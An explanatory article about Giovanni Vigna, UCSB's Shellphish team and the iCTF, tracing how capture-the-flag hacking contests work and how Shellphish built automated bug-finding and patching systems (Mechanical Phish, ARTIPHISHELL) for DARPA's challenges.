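# Giovanni Vigna, Shellphish and the iCTF: hacking contests as a test of automated security

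## How capture-the-flag contests work, and how Shellphish began

Giovanni Vigna is a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB), who studies flaws in software. He founded Shellphish, a hacking team of professors, students and former students, and since 2003 he has organised the International Capture The Flag competition (iCTF), a yearly hacking contest for universities around the world. He also directs ACTION, a $20 million research institute funded by the US National Science Foundation. Its researchers study how people and AI agents can work together on cybersecurity. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a command line.

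Hackers first held these contests for sport. Universities, with UCSB among the earliest, then began using them for teaching. The US government later held two contests for fully automatic systems to find out how much of the work a computer can do on its own, and Shellphish entered both.

Vigna came to UCSB from Milan in 1997 on a five-month post and never left, according to *Just the Hackers You Need*, a 2010 profile in the Santa Barbara Independent. He told the paper that he teaches security by having students do it themselves, because it has an unusually clear test: "Can you break it or not?" His nickname in Shellphish, "zanardi", comes from a character by the Italian comics artist Andrea Pazienza, according to his university page. He also co-founded Lastline, a malware-detection company that now belongs to Broadcom.

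### The flag and the two formats

A capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, is a security contest in which a team proves that an attack worked by producing a secret string of characters, the flag. The organisers put the flag where a program's normal protections keep it out of reach. To get it, a team needs an exploit, which is an input or program that uses a flaw to make software do what it should not. Nobody has to judge how good the attack was, because the organisers only check whether the team has the flag.

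CTFs come in two formats. In a challenge-based contest, also called jeopardy-style, teams solve separate puzzles set by the organisers, such as working out what a compiled program does, recovering evidence from a disk or analysing recorded network traffic. Harder puzzles carry more points, and the teams never touch each other's machines. In an attack-defence contest, which is played live, each team runs the same flawed programs, repairs its own copy and attacks the others'. Most people call both formats CTFs, but Vigna, Borgolte and colleagues (2014), in *Ten Years of iCTF*, compare the challenge-based kind to a take-home test and argue that only the live kind deserves the name.

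The best-known CTF takes place at DEF CON, the annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. At first, everyone attacked the same vulnerable machine, and whoever broke into a program first took the points. *Hit 'em Where it Hurts* (Doupé, Egele and colleagues, 2011) reports that in 2002 the organisers instead gave each team its own identical copy. Teams then had to defend as well as attack. When a team finds a hole in its own copy, it can attack the same hole in the others, but it also needs to fix its own before another team finds it.

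### One round of an attack-defence contest

Players call a network program with deliberate flaws a service, and each team must keep its services running and protect them. Vigna and colleagues give the example of a small social network, where a user opens an account with a name and password and writes a status that only that user can read after logging in.

The organisers' program, the scorebot, acts as such a user. It opens an account on every team's copy, with a password that only the organisers know, and stores the flag as the status. Later it logs in again and reads the status. If the flag is there, the service works. The rival teams learn the account name but not the password, so they can read the flag only by exploiting a flaw.

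Suppose a team studies its copy of the program and discovers that a certain malformed request skips the password check. The team needs to write and install a patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program's normal functions. It also needs to write an exploit that takes an account name and returns the status, and to keep running it against every opponent, because the scorebot plants new flags throughout the game and each one is worth points if the team hands it in before it expires. Opponents who have patched the flaw lose nothing, unless their patch also stops honest users from logging in, in which case they fail the scorebot's next check and lose points. Switching the service off doesn't help, because a service that is off fails every check.

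Players look for ways around these rules, and the organisers design the contest to counter them. The iCTF organisers disguise the scorebot's visits as traffic from randomly chosen teams, to stop teams from recognising the scorebot and serving it while shutting out everyone else. Each service also holds many flags, and the defenders can't tell which one counts, so they can't just block outgoing messages that contain the current flag. At DEF CON in 2004, Thayer watched rival teams record the scorebot's traffic and replay it at other machines, hoping the services would mistake them for the scorebot and give up their flags (*Hack . . . hack back . . . repeat*, 2004).

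How attack and defence combine into a score varies from year to year. A player's account of one edition, *DefCon CTF 2008 Overview* (2008), has this formula:

Total = (breakthroughs + steals + overwrites) × service level − penalties

A team earned breakthrough points for being among the first to exploit a service, a steal for reading a secret flag, and an overwrite for replacing a rival's flag with its own mark. The organisers multiplied these points by the team's service level, which was the share of their checks that the team's services had passed. A team with 1,000 attack points that passed half the checks would finish with 500, and a team with no working services would finish with nothing. Shellphish was familiar with this problem. *A Dozen Years of Shellphish*, a 2015 slide talk by Yan Shoshitaishvili, a member who plays as Zardus, lists a monitoring tool from 2009 next to the words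 "0% SLA!" SLA is the players' term for uptime.

Ten years on, the organisers counted the two sides separately. In Order of the Overflow's *DEF CON CTF 2018* (2018), the winning team has 400 points for attack and about 377 for defence, against 314 and 400 for the runner-up. (A third category made up the rest.)

Much of the work in a live round is repetitive. Teams run the same exploit against every opponent each time the flags change, while someone watches the incoming traffic. Teams write software for this. Josh Wang, a student who played in the DEF CON final, told Georgia Tech that the attack-defence format rewards a team's infrastructure and tools in a way the puzzle format does not. So even contests between humans involved plenty of automation, although people still found the flaws and decided what to do about them.

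### Why organisers mostly prefer puzzles

When Vigna and colleagues looked at the 50 leading contests on CTFtime, a website that lists and ranks them, only 8 were live. A live contest needs a network on which a hundred teams may be attacking one another at once, while a puzzle contest needs only puzzles and somewhere to submit the answers. On a live network, a team can knock a rival offline by accident as easily as on purpose. If the organisers' own system fails halfway through, they can't rerun the contest, because the players have already seen the services. Childers, Boe and colleagues (2010), in *Organizing Large Scale Hacking Competitions*, add that even a successful contest's material can't be reused, since players publish their solutions afterwards. They also note that it would be embarrassing for a hacking contest to depend on a scoring system that works only if the players behave.

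The uptime check may be the hardest part to get right. *A Brief History of CTF*, a set of slides by psifertex, a veteran of ten DEF CON finals, describes the programs that check uptime as "notoriously easy to game". To limit interference between teams, Order of the Overflow (2020), which ran the DEF CON contest from 2018 to 2021, gave many services a separate copy for each pair of attacker and defender, so a team that crashed a rival's service crashed it only for itself. With the 16 finalists of 2020, this comes to 240 copies of a single service.

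DEF CON uses puzzles to choose the teams for its live final. CTFtime (2023) lists 534 teams in that year's jeopardy-style online qualifier. Twelve teams played in the final.

### The founding of the team and the 2005 win

According to *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), Vigna founded Shellphish in 2005 to play the DEF CON CTF with his graduate students. But Bianchi, a member of the team, put the start in 2004 in the talk *A Dozen Years of Shellphish* (2015), and when UC Santa Barbara announced the team's victory in summer 2005, it added that the UCSB team had come second the year before. Probably a UCSB group was already playing in 2004 and the members later took the winning year as the beginning, but neither Bianchi nor the team explains the difference.

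About 180 entrants took part in the qualifying round in June 2005. Seven teams qualified and joined the previous year's winner, who had an automatic place, in a three-day final at the end of July. Shellphish won, and UC Santa Barbara reported that it carried out the most attacks, stole the most flags and produced the most original hacks, 19 in all. The team had twelve members: eight graduate students, an undergraduate, a former student who had gone to Apple, Vigna, and Christopher Kruegel, then an assistant professor in Vienna and later Vigna's colleague at UCSB.

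In *Short Interview with Giovanni Vigna*, the security blogger Richard Bejtlich (2005) asked Vigna whether his team had practised. Vigna said not really, but that he ran a contest between universities every year as part of his graduate class, which had perhaps given them more experience. He told Lemos (2005), in *Annual hacking game teaches security lessons*, that some members watched incoming traffic and running programs to see how others were attacking them, some kept the services up, and some picked a service and looked for flaws.

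Vika Felmetsger, a doctoral student, was one of the watchers. In *Interview with Def Con CTF Winning Team Member Vika Felmetsger* (Bejtlich, 2005), she called herself a "human IDS", after the intrusion detection systems that scan networks for attacks. When she spotted a successful attack, the team could work out which flaw it used, patch it, and sometimes use the same attack against the other teams. Bejtlich added a comment: "Against sophisticated intruders, only human analysts can prevail." Eleven years later, Shellphish returned to Las Vegas with a system that played without human analysts.

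Not everyone thought the 2005 game measured security. Crispin Cowan, who had led a rival team in earlier years, complained to Lemos that the organisers, a group called Kenshoto, now kept all the servers on their own machine. Cowan's team had made its name by moving the services onto a hardened operating system, which the new rules made impossible. Cowan argued that defence had become nearly worthless except to deny points to others. Kenshoto admitted playing defence down on purpose ("it is a hacking competition, after all") but pointed out that uptime still affected the score. Felmetsger's account suggests that defence did matter to the winners, though largely as a source of attacks to copy. But Cowan was right to question what the result proved, because reading unfamiliar software quickly and breaking it, as Shellphish had done, is a different skill from keeping an ordinary company's network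 safe.

Vigna also claims that Shellphish has played in more DEF CON CTFs than any other team in the world. Published results don't settle this. DEF CON's archive gives complete final standings for 2016, 2017, 2020, 2021 and 2023, and Shellphish is in all five, never higher than seventh. Order of the Overflow (2019) lists it as tied for tenth in another. Counting 2005, that makes seven finals, or eleven if the 2009 to 2012 contests that Shoshitaishvili recalls in his slides were all at DEF CON, as they seem to have been.

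The obvious rival is Carnegie Mellon's team, the Plaid Parliament of Pwning. Carnegie Mellon University (2025) counts nine victories for it in 13 years, the most of any team. It also came second in 2018, 2020 and 2021, so it has played in at least twelve finals, some of them as part of a joint team. Both figures are minimums, and Vigna may well be right, but confirming it would require a list of finalists for every year.

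### From one laboratory to several universities

Felmetsger's route into the team shows how it trained people. In autumn 2004 she took Vigna's network security class, where students wrote working exploits against real programs on a closed network and played two CTF exercises against each other. The next June she helped run the iCTF, and by the end of July she was at DEF CON. She told Bejtlich that she had never exactly joined Shellphish, because everyone in the research group was a member.

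The team then spread as its members graduated and moved away. Shoshitaishvili's slides trace members from Santa Barbara to Vienna, Boston, the Eurecom institute in France, London and Arizona State University. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Success in DARPA Cyberdefense Competition Nets Team a Trip to the Finals* (2024), Adam Doupé and Fish Wang, now professors at Arizona State, and Antonio Bianchi, now at Purdue, all earned their doctorates at UCSB. Shoshitaishvili, who was in the same laboratory, also became a professor at Arizona State.

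They brought in students of their own. ASU News' *Jackpot! ASU hackers win $2M at Vegas AI competition* (2024) includes interviews with two Arizona State members, a doctoral student who had been on the team for six years and an undergraduate who had joined while still in high school. UC Santa Barbara's *Shellphish Submits ARTIPHISHELL to the Final Round of the DARPA AI Cyber* (2025) put the wider group's membership in the hundreds. Contest money helps to keep the arrangement going. The team used part of a $2 million prize from 2024 to pay its students' tuition, according to the Santa Barbara Independent (2025).

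How much of this the contests caused is harder to tell, because the accounts come from members and their universities' press offices, and the students were already a select group. In 2010 Vigna's programme was admitting about 20 of 450 applicants a year, and some of those students would presumably have become professors without the contests.

Members have also made teaching material for people outside the team. The Shellphish Support Syndicate, a company that Doupé, Wang and Shoshitaishvili set up to support the team's contest entries, lists two projects besides the iCTF. One, how2heap, is a collection of short example programs that show how attackers abuse the heap, the part of memory that a program uses for data it creates as it runs. The other, pwn.college, is a free website where students learn by breaking into increasingly difficult practice programs. Vigna has also put his hacking class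 on YouTube.

All this is open to anyone, including people with bad intentions, and that has long been a worry. Vigna's answer in 2010 was that everything he taught was already on the internet, and that his class at least taught the ethics along with it. The reporter from the Santa Barbara Independent sat in on a session where Vigna showed students a new tool for taking over other people's Gmail and Facebook accounts, then warned them that anyone who ran it would be committing a felony.

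## The iCTF from 2003 to 2024: teaching students and producing research data

The iCTF grew out of an exercise at the end of Vigna's graduate class on network security, which he describes in *Red Team/Blue Team, Capture the Flag, and Treasure Hunt* (2003). For the first class he built a practice network of ten computers, some of them from parts left over from upgrades to the department's teaching labs. He divided the students into two teams. The Red Team had two hours to break into four machines and find a file called secret.txt on each. The Blue Team had to detect the attacks, but it couldn't patch flaws or block traffic, because Vigna thought a locked-down network would make a dull game. The Red Team got into every machine. The Blue Team detected most of the attacks and wrote the more sophisticated tools, but its members felt they were doing more work and having less fun, so in the second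 class both teams attacked and defended.

The 2002 exercise was a treasure hunt between two teams, each attacking its own copy of a company network. Vigna had split the class by surname, and by chance most of the best students landed on the same team. The teams raced through nine tasks, from scanning for active machines to diverting every employee's pay to their own account. The first team to finish a task got five points and the other got three. A team that ran out of time got a cheat sheet and no points. According to the iCTF site, the purpose was to create a dataset for research on multi-step attacks. The students had to log exactly what they had done in a machine-readable format, so that researchers could match the recorded traffic to the attacks that produced it.

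In December 2003 Vigna opened the exercise to other universities. The official history on the iCTF site gives the number of teams as fourteen, but Vigna and colleagues gave it as seven in their 2014 paper. The history names seven institutions, including West Point, Georgia Tech and UCSB, so perhaps most of them sent two teams and the paper counted institutions. Teams from Austria, Germany, Italy and Norway joined in 2004. The contest had 25 teams in 2006, 57 in 2009 and 123 in 2013, according to the paper.

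Only academic teams could play until 2017, when the organisers opened the contest to everyone. CTFtime (2017) lists 314 teams for that year, though the official history gives "more than 280". CTFtime lists 398 for 2019. The increase from 123 to 398 therefore reflects the new entry rule as well as any growth in interest among universities.

### How a program referees the contest

The scorebot uses a few short scripts for each service to determine which attacks succeeded, because no group of organisers could watch 123 teams attack one another and judge the results themselves. In the social network described earlier, the username is what Vigna and colleagues call the flag id, the password is the token, and the private status is the flag.

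| Script | Input | Task |
|---|---|---|
| setflag | username, password, status | log in and store the status |
| getflag | username, password | log in and return the status |
| benign | whatever an ordinary user would enter | use the service's other functions |
| exploit | username only | return the status without the password |

The organisers write the first three. The players write the exploit, although the organisers should also write one to make sure that the flaw can be exploited. Getflag and exploit differ only in that getflag has the password. Both return the same string, so a program can judge an attack by comparing the two results.

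The organisers divide the game into short rounds called ticks. In each tick, the scorebot runs setflag and then getflag with a new username, password and status for every service, and also runs the benign scripts. If every script succeeds, the service counts as up. If a script can't connect, the service is down. If it connects but gets the wrong answer, the service is "non-functional", usually because someone patched it carelessly.

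Even if the source of the scorebot's visits is disguised, a team could recognise them by their content or timing, for example if only the scorebot stored a status and retrieved it a minute later. The scorebot therefore also runs setflag and getflag with dummy values at random intervals, and most of its visits have no bearing on the current flag. A team has to treat every visitor as a possible scorebot, so the safest defence is to remove the flaw.

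The check does have a gap. If a patch breaks some function that none of the scripts use, the scorebot won't notice.

In the Cyber Defense Exercise, US military schools defend their networks while a human evaluator watches each team. Childers and colleagues consider this impractical for a large online contest. They had tried something similar in 2008, when their automatic scoring tools weren't ready on the day and about ten organisers judged the exploits by email. The messages piled up, and teams that got no answer wrote again. One team completed the final task with minutes to spare, which settled first place, but the organisers admit that they can't vouch for the rest of the ranking.

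Automatic scoring can fail as well. In 2007 a team from the University of South Florida broke the contest's trivia game, apparently by accident, and gained 35,000 points at once, according to the Santa Barbara Independent. In 2009 a team found that it could empty its rivals' accounts by making transfers of negative amounts through the game's bank, and reported the flaw to the organisers. Database errors also produced wrong scores that year, but the organisers had logged every transaction and could work out the correct ones. They have since advised recording each change to a score as a separate entry, with the reason for it.

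The organisers packaged this software as the iCTF framework so that other teachers could run their own contests. An early version from 2010 took a lot of skill to set up. The version Vigna and colleagues presented in 2014 builds the virtual machines automatically and comes with a collection of old services, which teachers can reuse as long as students don't look up the published solutions. A teacher can run a contest for about a dozen teams on one computer.

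### Contests designed as experiments

In 2008 the organisers gave up the usual format and had 39 teams each break into its own copy of the same network. The network belonged to a fictional terrorist group, Softerror.com, and had four machines. A team had to get through the web server, then through either the financial or the development server, and finally disarm a bomb on the fourth machine. This gave the organisers recordings of many groups attacking the same target independently, which would be very hard to collect outside a game.

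Cipriano, Zand and colleagues (2011), in *Nexat*, used the recordings to test whether a program can predict an attacker's next step. They started with 248,783 alerts from Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system. Their program groups these into sessions. An alert joins a session if it comes within five seconds of the last one and either shares a source or target with an earlier alert or comes from a machine that was an earlier target. The program then counts how often one alert precedes another. In the paper's worked example, alert B comes before alert E in four sessions and before alert F in two, so after B alone the program gives E a probability of two thirds. It also counts combinations of alerts and gives longer ones more weight. After B, C and D together, it gives F a probability of 78.5%.

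Cipriano and colleagues measured accuracy as the average probability that the program assigned to the alert that came next. They used the 33 teams that set off at least 100 alerts. When the program learned from a single team and predicted the others, its average accuracy was above 60% for 22 of the 33, but very poor for a few teams whose methods were unlike anyone else's. When it learned from 32 teams and predicted the remaining one, its accuracy averaged 94% and never fell below 80%.

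The contest made this easier than it would be on a company's network. Every team faced the same planted flaws, and firewalls fixed the order in which teams could reach the machines. An administrator seldom has 32 earlier break-ins to the same network to learn from. Because the program links only alerts that come within seconds of each other, a correct prediction may leave very little time to act.

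The 2011 contest was an experiment on risk. Shoshitaishvili, Invernizzi and colleagues (2014), in *Do You Feel Lucky?*, wanted to know how attackers weigh a bigger gain against a bigger chance of getting caught, and they built the question into the rules. The 89 teams earned "dirty money" by solving puzzles, but only clean points counted at the end. To convert money into points, a team had to capture a flag from an opponent's service and then choose how much to launder through it. The scoring program calculated the chance that the team would lose the money:

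Risk = ⅓ × [R × M/10 + f(N) + g(Q)]

R is a number between 0 and 1 that changed at random every two minutes for each service. M is the amount at stake, N is what the team had already laundered through that opponent, and Q is what it had laundered through that service. The function f(N) is ½ × [(N − 700)/(300 + |N − 700|) + 1], which rises slowly at first, reaches one half at 700 and then levels off. The function g is the same with 1,500 in place of 700. A team laundering 10 units for the first time, with R at 0.3, ran a risk of about 18%. If it had already laundered 700 units through the same opponent using other services, the risk was about 29%. When a team succeeded, the opponent's cut and the cost of laundering were deducted, and the program reduced what was left if the team's own services had been down.

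The Austrian team We 0wn Y0u won despite earning only 3,635 units of dirty money, compared with 5,400 for the Russian runner-up, MoreSmokedLeetChicken. The winner converted 49% of its money into points, and the runner-up 32%. Among the top ten teams, the final score correlated at 0.81 with the share converted and at 0.70 with the money earned. The paper concludes from this that handling risk well decided the top places, while money mattered more further down the table.

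The correlations are weak evidence for that. A team's score is roughly its money multiplied by the share it converted, so both were bound to correlate with the score, and with ten teams the gap between 0.81 and 0.70 could easily be chance. A comparison of three teams that had each earned 1,640 units is better evidence, although the researchers picked out those teams. The one that took an average risk of about 6% finished 14th, the one at 14% finished 19th, and the one at 27% finished 33rd. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues also acknowledge that their players were not professional criminals, and a student who got caught in this game lost only some of the team's dirty money.

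In 2012 and 2013 the teams gave each exploit to the organisers as a program instead of launching the attacks themselves, and the organisers decided when to run it. This helped research because the organisers knew for certain which parts of the recorded traffic were attacks, without relying on participants' reports. In Vigna's first class, the students' reports had been so imprecise that nobody could match the Red Team's attacks with the Blue Team's detections.

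A fair contest needs new services each time, and writing them takes the organisers weeks, so the 2015 iCTF required every team to write a vulnerable service to enter. Teams could score by attacking any service except their own, according to CTFtime (2015). This gave the organisers 35 new services and made the students practise creating flaws that were neither obvious nor impossible to find. However, only 35 teams took part, down from 123 two years earlier, probably because of the entry requirement.

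### What the students learned

Vigna and colleagues argue that students learn most before the contest begins. They compare the players to sprinters, who acquire their skill over months on the track and only show it in the race. In the months before a contest, they write, teams study past contests, plan their defences and build tools. They cite a survey in which half of the respondents had developed tools in preparation.

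Childers and colleagues sent the survey to the contact person of each of the 56 teams in the 2009 contest, and 35 replied. Eighteen said their team had developed tools specifically for the contest, and 17 said it had not. Thirty-three of the 35 said they had gained skill.

The people who answer such a survey are probably the keener ones. If none of the 21 teams that did not reply had built tools, the true share would be 32%, and if all of them had, it would be 70%. Each reply also came from one person who answered for about 15 players. Even a full set of replies would not show how much the students had learned. Measuring that would require testing them before and after, and comparing them with similar students who had spent the same months on ordinary coursework. Nobody appears to have done this for the iCTF.

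The survey has another weakness as evidence about preparation. The organisers kept the 2009 format secret until the contest, and many experienced teams expected the usual attack and defence. Instead, they had to take over the browsers of 1,024 simulated users. Any tools they had built beforehand were for a different kind of contest, and some of the 18 teams may have written their tools on the day.

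Other evidence partly supports the claim. Childers and colleagues report that teams of first-time players placed quite high in 2008 and 2009, when new formats had removed much of the veterans' advantage. That suggests preparation makes teams better at the usual format, though it doesn't show that the skill carries over to other work. Students also learned during the game. The Santa Barbara Independent reported that one of the two UCSB teams in 2007 finished third from last but captured some flags towards the end by copying attacks other teams had used against it. The contest was the final exam for both UCSB teams. It was a final exam again in 2011, when a student told the paper that it helped him understand what security work is like under time pressure.

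In 2013 the contest's theme was nuclear war, and each team had to develop a fictional weapons programme while the others tried to sabotage it. Vigna called the contest "very real world" in KEYT's *World’s Largest Computer Hacking Contest Happening at UCSB*, adding that professional hackers use the same kinds of flaws and techniques every day. That is a fair description of the techniques, but unlike someone defending a real network, the players knew that every service contained a flaw, because the organisers had put it there.

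He explained the contest's purpose in UC Santa Barbara's *Spy vs Spy*, also from December 2013. The US Department of Defense sponsored that year's exercise, which was about "cyber situational awareness", meaning that defenders should know which parts of a network matter most at a given moment and protect those first. The game kept changing which parts mattered most, to make the players "very surgical in protection and attack". In the same article Vigna said that "you can't be 80 percent secure", because anyone who is not fully secure is catastrophically insecure. That fits poorly with what the contest was teaching, since there is little point in deciding what to protect first if anything short of complete security is a catastrophe.

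### Puzzles for schools and undergraduates

The organisers held no contest in 2022, largely because of the pandemic, and brought it back in December 2023 in a very different format. The contest now lasted a week, and teams solved separate puzzles on AI and security instead of attacking each other. High schools and undergraduates had separate competitions. Teams could have at most ten members, and each needed an instructor to supervise its ethical behaviour, according to UC Santa Barbara (2023). The organisers vetted the teams, so the contest was once again closed to the general public.

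The new format suited beginners. A class could work on the puzzles in its own time instead of being online for the same few hours as everyone else, and veteran teams could not knock it out of the game. Vigna said the aim was to bring in the next generation of computer scientists a few years earlier. He told the Daily Nexus, UCSB's student newspaper, that flaws that had been "cool" in 2003 were now kindergarten material and that everything had become far more complicated. The added complexity is a reason to start younger, but it also means beginners have more to learn before they can attempt a current problem.

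Students lost the defensive half of the contest. They no longer had to patch a program while people were using it, or work out from the traffic how somebody had broken in. The organisers no longer needed the scorebot's elaborate visits either, since they only had to check whether a submitted flag was correct. Vigna and his co-authors had written in 2014 that only live contests deserve to be called capture-the-flag, and by that standard the iCTF no longer was one.

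A team from Purdue University won the undergraduate competition in 2023, and a school from Çorlu in Turkey won the other. In November 2024 the undergraduates had 25 puzzles and submitted 284 correct flags and 2,318 wrong ones, according to the ACTION Institute (2024). A team from UCSB, the organisers' own university, won, and one from the Bangladesh University of Engineering and Technology came second. The organisers hoped to have 50 schools at the next contest, which they planned for December 2025 and then postponed to March 2026.

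## Shellphish's two automated systems: Mechanical Phish in 2016 and ARTIPHISHELL in 2025

DARPA, the US defence research agency, adapted the attack-defence format for its Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016) by replacing the human players with machines. Each entrant had to build a cyber reasoning system, which finds, proves and repairs software flaws with no human involved during the contest. The challenge drew 104 teams (Fernandez, *Cyber-Gladiators*, 2016), and seven reached the final in Las Vegas in August 2016.

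Shellphish nearly stayed out of the contest. Fish Wang told Fernandez that the members had "big, huge arguments" about entering, because they were a research team and weren't sure what a contest would do for their research. They would also be starting behind some rivals that already had federal funding and years of work. They registered a few minutes before the deadline, put the work off for almost a year, and then built a first version in two and a half weeks. Team Shellphish admits that this version "crashed more than the binaries it was supposed to crash". It still qualified, and the team received $750,000 to build a proper one.

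Both sides of the argument were partly right. In the first months after qualifying, the members produced published research and large improvements to angr, the laboratory's open-source toolkit for analysing compiled programs. As the final approached, they had to drop research for engineering.

### A contest between machines

DARPA made the problem easier by writing a small operating system for the contest, called DECREE. It has no files and offers programs only seven operations, such as sending data, receiving data or getting more memory. Many team members thought this simplification did more than anything else to make the contest possible.

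The final had 95 rounds of at least five minutes, with up to 30 programs in play at once. The teams got the programs in compiled form, without source code. As in the iCTF of 2012 and 2013, the teams handed in their exploits and the organisers ran them. An exploit succeeded if it crashed the program while controlling both the address of the next instruction and one other value in the processor, or if it read four consecutive bytes from a secret area of memory, which served as the flag.

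For each program, a team's score in a round was:

Score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 100 and fell if a patch broke the program or slowed it down. Security was 2 if no rival exploited the team's copy in that round and 1 if at least one did. Evaluation ran from 1 to 2, depending on how many opponents the team's exploit hit, so hitting two of the six gave 1.33. If a team did nothing with a program and nobody attacked it, the team got 100 × 2 × 1 = 200 points a round.

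Installing a patch took the program out of play for a round, and the team scored zero for that program in that round. An exploited program still earned 100 points a round, so a patch raised the team's score only if rivals would otherwise have exploited the program for more than two rounds.

### How Mechanical Phish worked

Shellphish's 2016 system, Mechanical Phish, looked for flaws by fuzzing, which means running a program repeatedly with slightly altered inputs until something crashes. Its fuzzer, a widely used tool called AFL, records which jumps between blocks of code each input causes. AFL keeps any input that causes a new jump and alters it further, so it gradually reaches code deeper in the program.

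Fuzzing is fast but rarely gets past checks for specific values. If a program continues only when the first four bytes of input match a password, a random guess has about one chance in 4.3 billion of succeeding. Symbolic execution handles such checks easily. It treats the input as a set of unknowns, follows a path through the program, records the condition at each branch, and uses an equation solver to find an input that satisfies them all. But the number of paths can double at every branch, so thirty branches in a row can give more than a billion paths.

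Driller, the team's flaw finder, combines the two methods:

1. AFL fuzzes the program and keeps the inputs that reach new code.
2. angr retraces only those inputs symbolically, which keeps the number of paths small.
3. At each branch where the other direction leads to code AFL hasn't reached, the solver looks for an input that goes that way.
4. AFL gets the new inputs and carries on from there.

In the password example, AFL gets as far as the check, the solver supplies the password, and AFL explores whatever lies behind it.

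Two components tried to turn crashes into exploits. PovFuzzer changed a crashing input one byte at a time to learn which bytes controlled the next instruction. It was quick but failed if the program did any arithmetic on those bytes. Rex used angr to work out formulas for everything in memory at the moment of the crash, then tried standard attack techniques on them. A third component, Colorguard, looked for inputs that leaked secret data without crashing the program.

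The patching component, Patcherex, mostly added general protections to the compiled program instead of repairing the particular flaw. For example, it encrypted the addresses that tell a program where to continue after a function ends, so that an attacker would gain nothing by overwriting one. It could also add code to stop rivals from analysing or copying the patch.

### What patching did to the score

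Mechanical Phish captured 402 flags, more than any other system, and exploited 15 programs. It lost flags on 12 programs, fewer than any other system. It finished third with 254,452 points, behind ForAllSecure's Mayhem, with 270,042, and TECHx's Xandra, with 262,036. Mayhem won even though a breakdown kept it from capturing any flags after round 49.

Patching was the main reason for this odd result. The team expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the programs, because systems had crashed roughly that share in the qualifying round. Nick Stevens, a team member, told Fernandez that everything gets exploited in the human version of the game. So Mechanical Phish patched nearly everything. But even the worst-defended team lost flags on only 18 of the 82 programs. Shellphish lost about 17,000 points to downtime after patches, and it had to withdraw 17 of its 78 patches because they broke the program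 or slowed it too much.

Afterwards the team recalculated its score under other strategies:

| Strategy | Points | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch everything (what happened) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Connect and then do nothing | 255,678 | 3rd |
| Attack but never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Attack first, then patch | 271,506 | 1st |

These figures assume that the rivals would have behaved the same way. The hypothetical lead over Mayhem is also only about half a percent, which is within the margin of error. DARPA's measurements of identical, unpatched programs differed by up to 1.6 percentage points between teams, and Shellphish got the lowest readings. But these caveats are unlikely to account for the result in the second row, where an entry that did nothing would have beaten the system that captured the most flags. The final ranking was therefore a poor measure of the ability to find and exploit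 flaws.

The morning after the final, the organisers told the team that an outside check couldn't confirm its third place and that the fourth-placed team might move up. The organisers confirmed the result after spending two days extracting and examining the data again. Vigna told Fernandez that the team had done very well, since no other academic team finished in the top three. That is fair, although the top two teams also had academic origins.

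DARPA's rules had excluded human help. A follow-up study, *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017), proposed using people where they would help most. In a human-assisted cyber reasoning system, the computer still organises the work and selects the next step, but people can help when its search for flaws gets stuck. The helpers didn't need to be security experts, and the system would use their intuition sparingly so that it could still handle many programs.

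### Real code and language models

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge (2023–2025), replaced DECREE with real open-source software in C and Java, including the Wireshark network analyser and curl, a tool for transferring data. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough account of the contest. Its authors include organisers and members of three finalist teams, including the winning one, but nobody from Shellphish.

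The organisers planted most of the flaws themselves, modelled on old ones, so that a language model couldn't simply remember the answer. Some tasks covered a whole codebase and others only a recent change to it. Teams could submit four things:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof: an input that makes the program crash or misbehave | 1 to 2 |
| Patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
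| Verdict on whether an alert from a code-scanning tool is genuine | 0.5 to 1 |
| Report linking the proof, patch or alert for the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

The first three lost value over time, down to half at the deadline. Wrong submissions reduced a team's total for the task by 6% if half its submissions were right, and by 13% if 40% were right.

The teams no longer attacked each other, although each patch had to withstand the proofs every team had found. They didn't need working exploits either, since a crash was enough, so much of what Rex had done in 2016 was unnecessary in the new contest. Patches were worth three times as much as proofs.

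### The design of ARTIPHISHELL

Shellphish's entry, ARTIPHISHELL, had the widest range of techniques of any finalist, according to Zhang and colleagues, who count 53 components. The ACTION AI Institute counts "over 60 specialized agents". Both figures could be right, because one component can contain several agents and some contain none.

Fuzzing was still central, but language models now did much of the job that symbolic execution had done in Driller. They wrote small Python programs that generated inputs for parts of the code the fuzzer couldn't reach. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) describes a component called Grammar Guy, which used the models to write the rules of an input format so that the fuzzer could produce valid files instead of random bytes. The models also annotated the code to mark which changes inside the program the fuzzer should count as progress, which no other finalist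 tried. Zhang and colleagues list only the winning system as still combining fuzzing with symbolic execution.

Other agents worked without the fuzzer. Code scanners and language models flagged suspicious places in the code, and a weighted vote ranked them. One agent then tried to find an input that reached a flagged place, and another tried to turn that input into a crash.

ARTIPHISHELL had two ways of writing patches. In one, an agent could explore the code and revise its work. In the other, conventional program analysis gathered the relevant code and a language model wrote the patch in a single attempt. The system rebuilt the program with each candidate, ran the project's own tests and up to 20 proofs, had a language model criticise the patch, and fuzzed the result for five minutes. Then it waited at least an hour before submitting, in case further proofs showed that one patch could cover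 several crashes. Waiting lost it points under the time rule but avoided duplicates.

### The 2025 final

The final ran for about 143 hours in August 2025, with 53 tasks, of which 48 counted. Each team had $85,000 in cloud computing and $50,000 in credit for language models. These are the scores from Zhang and colleagues, with the accuracy penalty already deducted:

| Team | Proofs | Patches | Alerts | Linked reports | Penalty | Total |
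|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 9.6 |

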